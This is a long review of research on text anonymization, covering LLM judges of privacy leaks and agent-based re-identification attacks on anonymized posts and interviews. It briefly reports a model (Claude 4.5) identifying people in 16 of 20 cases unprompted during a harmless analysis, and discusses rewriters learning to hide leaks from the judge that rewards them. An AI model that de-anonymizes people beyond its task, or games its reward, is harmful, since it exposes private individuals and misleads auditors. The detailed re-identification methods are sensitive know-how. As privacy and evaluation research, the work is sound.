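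Judges do better when they have a specific question to answer. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of AI agents, gives its judge a list of protected details. The judge agreed with people on 95.5% of 157 details, and on whether anything on the list had leaked in 92.0% of 50 tasks. In *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants in group conversations, agreement on 103 samples ranged from 94% to 96%, depending on which model wrote the replies. These samples are small, so the rates are quite uncertain. For the 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.2% to 96.8%.

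Judges also err in different directions. *PrivacyBench* (2025) counts a leak only if a conversation reveals the core of a secret completely and explicitly. Its judge matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations but sometimes flagged hints that this rule excludes. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, the judge matched the majority of three people in 88% of cases. It raised only five false alarms but missed about 10% of leaks, so *CI-Work* treats its published leak rates as a lower bound. This is correct if missed leaks also outnumber false alarms in the main experiment, which depends on how common leaks are there.

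Lost content is harder to judge than leakage. *PrivAct* (2026) reuses the judge from PrivacyLens and repeats the original validation figures, which use kappa, another measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judge and four people reached 0.82 for leaks but only 0.56 for helpfulness. Li and colleagues had people check 50 of their quality judge's comparisons. People agreed 70.8% of the time when the judge rated the local model's reply worse than ChatGPT's, and 65.4% of the time when it rated the local reply at least as good. The second figure is weak because votes for the local reply and votes for a tie both counted as agreement, so picking one of the three options at random would have scored about 67%.

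Whether an omission matters depends on what a reader thinks the task requires, and strong judges disagreed substantially about this. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) showed the judges how people had annotated other replies to the same prompt. This raised agreement between every pair of judges and brought their verdicts closer to the researchers' own careful labels on 30 test items. The method needs human annotations for each prompt, so it suits a fixed test set better than live traffic.

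Human labels can also be unreliable. For *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight annotators labelled the same ten outputs on three criteria, and pairs agreed on all three only 39.5% of the time. On 400 other outputs, each labelled by one person, the automated judges matched the human label 82% to 87% of the time on one criterion. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures, since agreeing on all three criteria is harder. But with one label per output, nobody can tell whether a mismatch is the judge's mistake or the annotator's. Several people should label at least some of the validation cases and settle disagreements by discussion.

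The PDC-Bench researchers also set a passing mark before they compared the judges with people. To pass, a judge's agreement with the human labels could be at most five percentage points below its agreement with an earlier set of carefully checked labels. Setting the mark first makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result.

### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can decide which rewriter looks best. By the word and meaning tests used in its training, Huang and colleagues' rewriter leaked on 8.0% of general requests and 4.2% of medical ones. Their judge found at least one leak in 68.4% of its rewrites. These are the judge's results, as percentages of rewrites:

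| Kind of leak | Presidio | PAPILLON | PUFT | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51.8 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 23.0 |
| Semantic | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Inferential | 10.6 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Combination | 34.6 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| At least one kind | 86.2 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Two or more kinds | 12.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4.2 |

The trained rewriter's most common problem was leaving in combinations of clues that were harmless on their own but could identify someone together. The training reward checked each span separately, so it did not penalize these combinations.

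Huang and colleagues write that their trained rewriter had the lowest combined rate of direct and semantic leaks, but their table contradicts this. The two rates add up to 25.2% for the trained rewriter and 20.0% for PAPILLON. These sums count a rewrite twice if it contains both kinds of leak, but the trained rewriter's direct leaks alone come to 23.0%, more than PAPILLON's two rates combined.

The figures for PUFT also contain an error. The rates for its four kinds of leak add up to 70.1%, which is less than the 70.4% of rewrites that reportedly had at least one kind. Since 6.9% had two or more, the rates should add up to at least 77.3%. The trained rewriter's two-point lead over PUFT on "at least one kind" is therefore unreliable.

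The gap between 8.0% and 68.4% has several possible causes. The judge checks for inferences and combinations, which the word tests ignore. But it also found far more direct leaks, which are details copied almost word for word, even though both methods check for them. One reason may be that the judge can count details the task needs. Its instructions cover sensitive details, "especially" nonessential ones, so they don't exclude essential ones. For example, a perfect rewrite of the nurse's request keeps "pregnant", and the judge could flag it. The word tests, in contrast, can miss leaks because they exclude any sensitive span that shares words with an essential one.

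Some flags may be mistakes, because GPT-4o-mini had no population figures for deciding whether a set of clues fits only a few people. Huang and colleagues report no comparison between this judge and human reviewers. They say an appendix gives human agreement figures for a different judge, which checked the benchmark's labels, but the appendix contains none. Reading 50 of the direct leaks and noting whether each detail was essential would show how many are real failures.

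GPT-4o-mini also scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for utility and for the risk of re-identification. Only 11.2% of the trained rewriter's outputs scored above 0.7 for utility and at most 0.5 for risk, compared with 14.8% of Presidio's. But 3.6% of the trained rewriter's outputs had the worst outcome, low utility with high risk, compared with 9.0% of Presidio's. The trained rewriter therefore looks best on avoiding the worst outcome, Presidio on the share of rewrites that are both useful and low-risk, and PAPILLON on details copied or paraphrased.

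Before seeing the results, the developer should choose the measure based on who will read the text. A company that already has the user's name and payment card learns nothing about her identity from a combination of clues, so direct leaks of sensitive facts matter more. If the text will appear on a public website, combinations of clues may matter most.

### The same rewriters under three judges

Another check is to score the same rewrites with different judges. *GRASP* evaluates its own model and SEAL, the older method it builds on, using three judges from different model families. Each judge inferred personal traits from the rewrites and rated their utility. The table gives each method's best overall score, which is privacy gained minus utility lost.

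| Judge | Main set: SEAL | Main set: GRASP | Hard set: SEAL | Hard set: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.368 | 0.396 | 0.266 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3 | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.346 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.299 | 0.357 |

GRASP beat SEAL in all six comparisons. It was ahead in 33 of the 36 comparisons between single rounds and trailed by less than 0.01 in each of the other three. The 36 comparisons involve the same texts and the same two models, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments. Still, GRASP's lead doesn't seem to depend on any one judge.

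Scores varied between judges more than the ranking did, especially for utility. After two rounds on the main set, the three judges inferred 24% to 26% of traits correctly from GRASP's rewrites, but GPT-OSS rated the rewrites' utility at 0.704 and the other two rated it at about 0.815. After six rounds, the utility ratings ranged from 0.491 to 0.689. The best number of rounds also depended on the judge. On the hard set, GRASP's overall score was highest after five rounds when Qwen3 was the judge and after two when GPT-OSS was. A developer could reasonably use these results to choose GRASP over SEAL, but not to set a minimum utility score or decide how many rounds to run.

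The researchers did not publish the same check for the loops that use Gemini and Claude. With GLM-5 as judge, those loops beat GRASP on the hard set by less than 0.01. Changing the judge moved GRASP's best score by as much as 0.06, so a different judge could easily reverse that ranking.

For privacy, the highest leak rate from any competent attacker is the most useful to report, because a weak attacker makes every rewrite look safer. There is no equivalent rule for utility, where the best way to find the most accurate judge is to compare the judges' scores with human ratings of a sample.

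### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge is wrong, simple arithmetic gives a better estimate of the leak rate. Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean rewrites that it leaves unflagged. The flags come from real leaks that the judge catches and clean rewrites that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

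Rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 12% of rewrites as leaking identifying details, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated true leak rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.65, or about 10.8%. Out of 1,000 rewrites, about 108 leak. The judge catches about 75 of them, misses 32 or 33, and wrongly flags about 45 clean rewrites. The flagged rate is close to the estimated true rate only because the missed leaks and false flags nearly cancel out.

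An automated judge's missed leaks and false flags don't cancel out when leaks are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 rewrites leak, and the judge catches 70% of leaks but wrongly flags 5% of clean rewrites. It would flag 14 of the 20 leaks and 49 of the 980 clean rewrites, so 78% of its flags would be false. If the rewriter never leaked, the judge would still flag about 50 rewrites. As the rewriter improves, a larger share of the flags are false, so it becomes more important for people to check them.

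If 2% of rewrites leak identifying details, a judge that never flags anything would miss every leak and still agree with human reviewers 98% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity, or the counts behind them, along with any agreement figure.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the 95% specificity was estimated from 100 clean rewrites, the true value could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. With the same 12% of rewrites flagged, the estimated leak rate would range from about 2% to 15%. The judge's error rates can also differ between rewriters. A judge that catches 70% of planted names and addresses may catch far fewer of the clues that a well-trained rewriter leaves behind. The validation cases should therefore include real outputs from the rewriter under test, both flagged and unflagged, because missed leaks are all in the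 unflagged group.

A similar correction would substantially lower PAPILLON's headline result. Its judge rated the final reply at least as good as ChatGPT's on 85.5% of requests. In the validation sample, people confirmed 65.4% of such verdicts and overturned 29.2% of the verdicts that the local reply was worse. If the same proportions held in the main test, people would find the reply at least as good on about 60% of requests (0.855 × 65.4% + 0.145 × 29.2%). The local model working alone would fall from 81.5% to about 59%, so delegation would add between one and two points instead of four. These estimates are not reliable, because the validation had only 50 pairs and used replies from a different local model. But the correction is larger than most reported differences between methods.

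Even when people find no leaks in a sample, other rewrites may still leak. If the true leak rate were 1%, a careful check of 300 randomly chosen rewrites would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none. Finding no leaks in 300 rewrites therefore puts the upper limit on the leak rate at about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates this limit, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no leaks found. A service that rewrites a million requests a month could pass the 300-rewrite check and still leak about 10,000 times a month.

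The limit is higher if people check only the rewrites a judge has flagged. If the judge catches 70% of leaks and people confirm none among 300 judged rewrites, the true leak rate could still be about 1.4%. This calculation also assumes that the rewrites are independent, so 300 rewrites from a few users or one template provide weaker evidence.

### Why the reward cannot also be the audit

A judge that supplied the reward during training can't provide an independent test of the result. Training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely, whether they score well because they contain no identifying details or because the judge missed some.

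Suppose a rewriter leaks on 20% of requests and the judge catches 70% of those leaks. Training then penalizes the leaks on 14% of requests, but not those on the other 6%. If training removes every leak that the judge can catch, the judge will report almost none, but the real rate will still be 6%. It could be higher, because the rewriter can also learn to replace leaks that the judge catches with ones that it misses. The correction formula won't reveal this, because it assumes that the judge still catches 70% of leaks, when the judge's sensitivity on this rewriter has fallen to nearly zero.

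GRASP penalizes the rewriter whenever the small attacker makes a confident guess, right or wrong. The penalty is meant to prevent one version of this problem, in which the rewriter disguises a clue so that the attacker guesses wrong. Only a separate attacker can detect such a disguise. The search agent that Gurung and colleagues trained fits the same pattern. When the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the attacker whose labels had shaped the privacy penalty, measured leakage rose by about half for the untrained model but more than doubled for the trained one. The Opus results cover only 100 of the chains, so they are suggestive at most.

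A newer model from the same company may not be independent enough to serve as the judge. In Meisenbacher and colleagues' study, the three OpenAI models agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.98, so they probably miss many of the same details. The same problem can arise when related models label the training data and judge the results. GPT-4o labelled or checked much of Huang and colleagues' training data, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. If both overlook the same kind of detail, the reward won't penalize leaving it in, and the judge won't flag it.

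The developer should also keep the audit judge out of decisions made during development. If they train ten versions and release the one with the best audit score, they have selected partly for that judge's mistakes, even though no version was trained on its scores. They can use one judge for training, a second for choosing between versions, and a third, from a different model family, only once at the end, on texts that weren't used in any earlier step. People should then read a random sample of the rewrites that passed.

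## Testing whether people can still be identified

An automated judge usually sees only the original text and the rewrite. Someone trying to identify the writer can also search the web, buy a list of names or compare the text with other documents. A re-identification test gives an attacker this kind of outside information and counts how many people the attacker identifies correctly. Researchers ran such tests on tables of data long before language models could run them on text.

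### Three results from before language models

Using summaries of the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that 87% of Americans probably shared their sex, exact birth date and five-digit ZIP code with nobody else. Replacing the ZIP code with the town lowered the figure to 53%, and replacing it with the county lowered it to 18%.

To identify the people in such records, an attacker also needs a list that links the same three facts to names. Sweeney bought such a list, the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It had 54,805 voters, and the city's five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates allow about 365,000 combinations.

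Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found lower shares of unique people than Sweeney's 87%, with 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He also found that replacing the full date of birth with only the year cut the share to 0.2%. The typical person under 50 then shared all three facts with about 200 people.

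A unique combination of details also doesn't always reveal a person's name. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers in a public DNA project, 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. She named 241 of them, or 42%, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, counting nicknames as matches. The other volunteers were presumably missing from the voter rolls and public records she used, or shared their details with someone else.

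In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, wrote a program that scores every record by how closely it matches the few ratings an attacker knows. It gives more weight to rarely rated films, and reports a match only if the best score is well above the second best. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to 14 days, it could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to three days, it could single out 68%.

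The researchers calculated these percentages by sampling the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. They also matched some records to public ratings on the film site IMDb, but Lermen and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on real data had to rely on manual checks or guesswork to confirm their matches.

In the third classical result, from 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes this as distinguishing individuals from each other, which is more careful than the common description of identifying 95% of phone users. To name someone, an attacker must already know four places where that person was, and when. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that people could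 still be singled out in larger datasets. Its lowest estimate of the risk was 22%, while the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts at most 5%.

All three attacks need data in columns, such as dates, ratings or coordinates. Forum posts aren't organized that way, so until recently somebody had to read them and follow up the clues by hand to identify anyone.

### Recall and precision

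Suppose 1,000 nurses post on a forum without their names, and an attacker has a staff directory that lists all of them. The attacker proposes a name for 500 of the nurses and gives up on the rest. Of the 500 proposed names, 450 are right and 50 are wrong.

Recall is the share of nurses the attacker named correctly, 450 ÷ 1,000 = 45%. Precision is the share of its guesses that were correct, 450 ÷ 500 = 90%. An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing only when it is confident, but this lowers recall. Wrong guesses matter too, because each one attributes a nurse's posts to somebody who didn't write them.

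Precision also depends on how many of the writers are in the attacker's directory. Suppose the directory lists only 100 of the 1,000 nurses. At the same rates, the attacker names 45 of those 100 correctly and 5 wrongly. If it also wrongly names someone for 5% of the 900 unlisted nurses, it makes 45 more mistakes, and precision falls to 45 ÷ 95, or about 47%. Recall is still 45%, because it counts only the listed nurses. A test in which every writer is listed therefore makes an attacker look more reliable than it would be in practice.

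### What language models changed

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents, which received only a plain description of the task and could write their own code. Each agent had to find one subscriber among 1,000. Given only two ratings, both slightly altered, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, with large differences between samples. The older program found it 56.0% of the time when it tolerated date errors of up to 14 days and 60.2% when it tolerated errors of up to 21 days. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the altered dates were off by up to 21 days. With four or more ratings, every method exceeded 90%.

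Ko and colleagues also gave an agent search histories that AOL released in 2006, which the older program could not use. The agent had web access but no list of candidates. From 40 histories, it produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate with public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% rate is not an estimate for AOL users in general.

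Lermen and colleagues designed a larger attack on text, in stages:

1. In extraction, a model turns each person's posts into a short profile of facts, such as their city, profession and hobbies.
2. In search, software converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles have similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. In verification, a stronger model compares the closest candidates with the target and picks the likeliest. The system then scores its confidence in the match and makes no guess if the score is too low.

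The researchers used accounts for which they already knew the correct matches. In the first dataset, 987 people had put their LinkedIn address on their account at Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match them to the LinkedIn profiles again. For the second dataset, they split film fans' Reddit activity into posts in the main film community and posts in smaller ones. For the third, they split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them. The table gives recall in percent.

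| Dataset | Candidates | Language models, at 90% precision | Language models, at 99% precision | Older method, at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2 | 45.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Reddit, earlier to later | 10,000 | 67.3 | 38.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's summary reports up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near 0% for the best method without language models. Two results are close to 68%. The table shows 67.3%, compared with 0.4% for the older method at the same precision. The LinkedIn test reached 68.3% with only 1,000 candidates, but this fell to about 55% with the full 89,000.

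Verification accounts for much of the improvement. In the LinkedIn test, adding verification to search raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%.

In the test on earlier and later Reddit comments, the comparison with the older method is uneven, because the older method used only the communities each person had posted in, while the language models used the text of the comments. The film test is fairer because both methods started from the same extracted film ratings, and there the language models' gain was much smaller. In that test, people who mentioned more films were also easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who mentioned one film on both sides of the split and 48.1% for people who mentioned ten or more.

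All the test accounts are probably easier to match than a careful person's secret account. People who publish their LinkedIn address aren't trying to hide who they are, and two halves of one account resemble each other. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be about the same for secret accounts.

They also calculate that the attack would keep about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. To reach that precision, the attack could wrongly name only about one in a million people who have no match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. The result must therefore come from a setting at which the attack wrongly named none of them. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate fewer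 than 2% of the attack's guesses would be correct.

### Interviews that a company had already redacted

In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent access to the open web and, for each user, a profile edited to remove names and handles. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and gave the wrong name for 25, a precision of 90%. It correctly named only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, probably because most of their comments were about ordinary software jobs.

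In December 2025, Anthropic released interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases pointed to a single author. Lermen and colleagues later ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be right.

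Neither study could confirm its matches, because the participants' names are not public. A wrong match can look convincing if two scientists work on similar projects, and when the model abstains, its best guess may still have been correct. To measure success properly, researchers needed similar interviews with participants whose identities were known.

### An agent with web search against anonymized interviews

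In *AGENTDOXX* (October 2026), Wen and Li built such a test at Northeastern University with 822 simulated interviews. They began with real people who had identified themselves in a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives. A model collected facts about each person from web pages the person had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview in which the person answers eight questions about using AI at work, mentioning some of the facts but no direct identifiers.

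Reviewers checked interviews that other models had flagged and removed every personal name. They also removed details that pointed to the speaker, such as a company the speaker had founded, but could keep the name of a company where the speaker was an ordinary employee. Thirty people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as chance.

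The attacker is a language model that reads an interview, makes up to ten web searches and proposes one or more names. Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and hid any search results that came from the original Reddit forum. The best five combinations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews.

Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people without search, using what they had learned in training. When a search brought up the person's name, the attackers got the right answer 91.2% of the time. Finding a page with the name on it was harder, and even the best attacker did so for only 53.3% of interviews.

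An attacker can also judge which of its guesses are more likely to be correct. For six of the attackers with web access, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high or very high confidence.

The scoring favors the attacker in two ways. An attacker that proposes several names for an interview succeeds if any of them is right. A name also counts as right if its spelling is close enough to the true one, with a Jaro-Winkler similarity threshold of 0.80. By the usual formula, "David Moore" scores 0.89 against "David Miller", so some wrong names may have counted as correct. Checking the accepted matches by hand would show how many.

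The people in the test were also unusually easy to find, since the interviews drew on their own web pages. Wen and Li ran a similar attack on all 1,250 real interviews in the Anthropic collection, which also covers people in other occupations. The attack produced a name that passed repeated checks for only 43 interviews (3.4%), usually because the same name came up in at least three of four runs. Even these 43 identifications are uncertain, because a model can make the same mistake three times.

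### Which anonymization methods helped

Wen and Li then applied different treatments to 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had correctly identified the speaker. The table shows the share in which 12 attackers named the right person. Selecting only these interviews makes the starting rate high, so it is more useful to compare the rows with each other.

| Treatment | Characters changed (%) | Average attacker (%) | Best attacker (%) |
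|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0 | 75.1 | 97.2 |
| Presidio masks names and other listed types | 0.42 | 62.0 | 85.3 |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50 | 45.9 | 65.7 |
| A trained model finds risky phrases, then paraphrasing | 0.91 | 48.4 | 72.7 |
| A trained model finds risky phrases, then redaction | 2.64 | 35.1 | 55.9 |
| False details replace true ones | 0.85 | 34.2 | 56.6 |

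Presidio had little left to mask because the personal names were already gone. Wen and Li write that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews Presidio had masked. The best single attacker, Kimi K3, had the same score. Either no other attacker identified anyone whom Kimi missed, or the combined figure should be higher.

False details gave attackers the lowest average success rate, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Several attackers noticed that a detail contradicted the rest, took it for a transcription error and still named the right person because the other details fit.

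Wen and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model in the table, to find the phrases that had helped earlier attackers, using records of those attackers' searches and reasoning. Redacting those phrases worked almost as well as inserting false details, without adding anything untrue. But the model removed about six times as much text as Presidio did, so some of the benefit may come simply from deleting more. A comparison with deleting the same amount of text at random would separate the two effects. The attackers that supplied the training records also ran the final test, and nobody measured how useful the redacted interviews still were.

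In another condition, Wen and Li left the text unchanged and instructed the attackers not to identify anyone. Average success fell to 21.6%, but a real attacker can leave that instruction out.

### The details that gave people away

Most of the revealing passages contained nothing that a masking tool looks for. Wen and Li found that the identifying information was in ordinary phrasing, such as a mention of someone's role together with a project and a time period. If the nurse wrote, "I set up the sepsis training for night staff at a Texas hospital in 2021," Presidio might mask the state and the year. A hospital newsletter about the training could still lead to her, and a paraphrase of the sentence would still mention the training.

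The first answer in each interview, in which people described their work, contained nearly half of the personal facts that remained, so a publisher with limited time should check that answer first.

On average, attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, research field and publications appear together in public indexes, which narrows the search to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. They did not test these explanations separately, and the actors' interviews also mentioned fewer known facts about them than the journalists' or authors' interviews did. Still, the pattern suggests that a rewriter should consider what people can find by searching for a person, because a sentence that is safe for one writer may identify another.

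### Why German hospital letters looked very safe

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reached a far more reassuring result in *The Text Beside the Image*. They studied pseudonymization, which replaces each name with a realistic substitute and aims to use the same substitute for that person throughout a collection. In an October post with the same title, lead researcher Maier (2026) writes that with enough detectors "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

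The team combined 13 detectors, including Presidio and several language models, and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged. In 400 German hospital discharge letters, the system missed one of 2,800 mentions of people, but it also changed about 13% of the words and other tokens that were not identifiers.

Using many detectors helped. On 58,636 emails from the company Enron, the combination left 152 names in place. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, 1,816 names remained.

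Maier and colleagues then ran three attacks. In the first, they compared the frequency of each substitute with the frequency of real names, hoping that the most frequent substitute stood for the most common name. This identified nobody in any of the four collections they tested.

The second attack compared the words around a person in one document with the words around people in others. On the emails, it ranked the right person first 71.98% of the time before pseudonymization and 0.93% afterwards. A version trained on labelled examples reached 3.94%, far above the 0.03% expected by chance. On the hospital letters, the simple version identified nobody, and the trained version identified about one person in 138 cases (0.71%).

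The low success rate of the attack on the rewritten hospital letters doesn't show that they are safe, because the attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time on the untreated letters. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so there was no other letter to link it to, and discharge letters describe all patients in much the same words. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures "describe the corpus more than the protection".

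In the third attack, a language model chose between ten names for one masked mention. On the court judgments from Pilán and colleagues' benchmark, it picked the right name 99.5% of the time from the original text, 11.0% with substitutes and 34.0% with placeholders such as "[PERSON]". Guessing would give 10%. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized some of these published cases and that false names misled it. But an attacker can easily remove this extra protection by replacing every substitute with a placeholder. On the hospital letters, which are not freely available, accuracy was close to chance with both substitutes and placeholders.

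The German and American studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Simulated interviews | German hospital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Invented answers, built from facts on real people's web pages | Letters that were already de-identified, with names put back in for the test |
| Outside information | The web and the model's memory | A public list of common names, other letters, and a shortlist of ten names |
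| What counts as success | Naming the real person | Recovering an inserted name, or linking letters about the same patient |
| Success on the text before treatment | 47.0% to 48.3% for the best attackers | 2.73% for linking letters |

Both results can be correct. A professor's career is on the web, but a patient's blood results usually are not, so a stranger with a search engine might well fail to identify most patients. The German study did not test this, and the letters kept their dates. If a newspaper reported a bus crash on the day a patient was admitted with a broken pelvis, the date could link the patient to the crash.

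Maier concludes that "the leak is the identifier you failed to find" and advises working on better detection. His evidence supports this for names, but the conclusion doesn't hold in general, because attackers succeeded on the simulated interviews even though the text contained no personal names. The German attacks were designed to recover names or link documents, so they couldn't show whether someone could be identified from their story alone.

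### Passing a trait test is not enough

Ko and colleagues stress that re-identifying someone takes more than inferring their attributes, but a rewrite that prevents such inference can still identify its writer. Suppose someone writes, "I once swam across a lake dressed as a lobster to raise money for charity." The sentence reveals almost nothing about the eight attributes that SEAL and GRASP try to hide, so an attacker limited to those attributes would report that the text was safe. But one search might bring up a local news story with the swimmer's name and photograph.

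An attacker can also infer details about someone correctly without identifying them. If it worked out a person's sex, ZIP code and year of birth, it would typically still have around 200 candidates, by Golle's figures. So a developer can't convert a score on one test into a score on the other.

This gap affects most of the evidence for rewriters trained against a simulated attacker. The main tests of SEAL and GRASP used comments by invented people. Nobody could find those people on the web, however bad the rewrite, so the results don't measure resistance to re-identification. The test of PrivMeSA, the medical agent, came closer because its attacker searched a registry of real patients, though only for a few types of fact. Wen and Li tested masking, paraphrasing, false details and their own phrase-finder, but none of the rewriters trained against an attacker. Some newer defences, such as AURA,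 are designed for attackers that search.

A model can identify people even when nobody intends it to. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the user had asked only for a harmless analysis. A remote model that receives a rewritten request could do the same if it has tools and the right documents.

To test a rewriter for published text, a developer needs writers whose identities are known and who have agreed to take part. The agent should try to identify each writer from both the original and the rewrite, so the developer can check whether it succeeds on the original when it fails on the rewrite. The sample should include both people who are easy to find online and people with little presence there, and the results should include correct names, wrong names and abstentions.

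The result will also go out of date. On the interviews that Presidio had masked, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named the right person 26.6% of the time with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, did so 79.0% of the time on the same text at its highest reasoning setting. Part of that difference is because the earlier model was a small one. But a publisher can't take back text that others have already copied, so later attackers will be able to read it too.

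## Reducing what remains and deciding when a rewrite is safe enough

Agents with web search could still name many of the people whose interviews Wen and Li had masked or paraphrased. A publisher can look for and rewrite the details those agents rely on, but some risk will remain, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough to release the text.

### Rewriting only the risky parts

The loop of attacker and anonymizer that Staab and colleagues devised hides a fixed list of eight traits, such as age and occupation. It can miss a detail that is peculiar to one person, such as a project they led. Running a web-search agent after every edit might catch such details but would cost too much. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, describe AURA, a system that uses web search once, at the start, and cheaper checks after that. It works in five steps:

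1. A model with web search reads the transcript and adds to the eight traits any other details that could identify this speaker. AURA also summarises what a researcher might want from the interview, such as experiences, beliefs and specialist knowledge.
2. The older loop rewrites the transcript until its attacker can infer nothing on the longer list, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.
3. Software compares the result with the original. Each passage that the loop changed becomes a gap in the original text, and the loop's wording survives only as a suggestion for filling it.
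4. A model writes several sets of replacements for the gaps and leaves everything else word for word.
5. An attacker model and a utility checker score each candidate, and AURA picks one.

Suppose the nurse says in an interview, "I set up the sepsis training for night staff at a Texas hospital in 2021." The first step might add "projects the speaker led" to the list. The loop would then change the training, the night staff, the state and the year, and these become four gaps. One candidate might read, "I set up some clinical training for colleagues at a large hospital in the early 2020s."

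AURA chooses between candidates using three scores. It first rejects any that are still too specific on too many points. From the rest, it picks the one from which the attacker infers least, using lost content only to break ties. If candidate A scores 3 for leakage and 9 for lost content, and candidate B scores 4 and 1, AURA picks A, although B is nearly as private and much more useful. A publisher who cared more about the research could set a limit on leakage and pick the most useful candidate below it.

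The researchers tested AURA on 53 real interviews from the Anthropic collection. They chose these because an earlier web-search attack had linked each one to a particular person or a small group. To measure utility, they listed 4,758 pairs of facts, each linking something about the speaker's background to something the speaker said. A judge model then checked how many pairs a reader could still recover. The table shows how many of the 53 speakers each attacker named.

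| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1 |
| AURA with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0 |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, eight traits only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7 |
| Older loop with GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5 |
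| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |

The longer list accounts for most of the gain in privacy. With GPT-4.1, it cut the three attackers' total successes from 32 to 10 and lowered utility by less than one point. Filling gaps instead of rewriting everything seems to help utility, since AURA recovered 6.4 points more than the older loop when both used the same eight traits. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.1 to 12.7 points, so the true benefit could be tiny.

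AURA still lost about a quarter of the pairs, and most of the loss was in people's backgrounds. The eight-trait version with GPT-4.1 kept 95.1% of the facts about what people said but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were. A researcher could still study what people think of AI, but would find it harder to compare nurses with teachers. This loss is hard to avoid because background facts are often the ones that identify someone.

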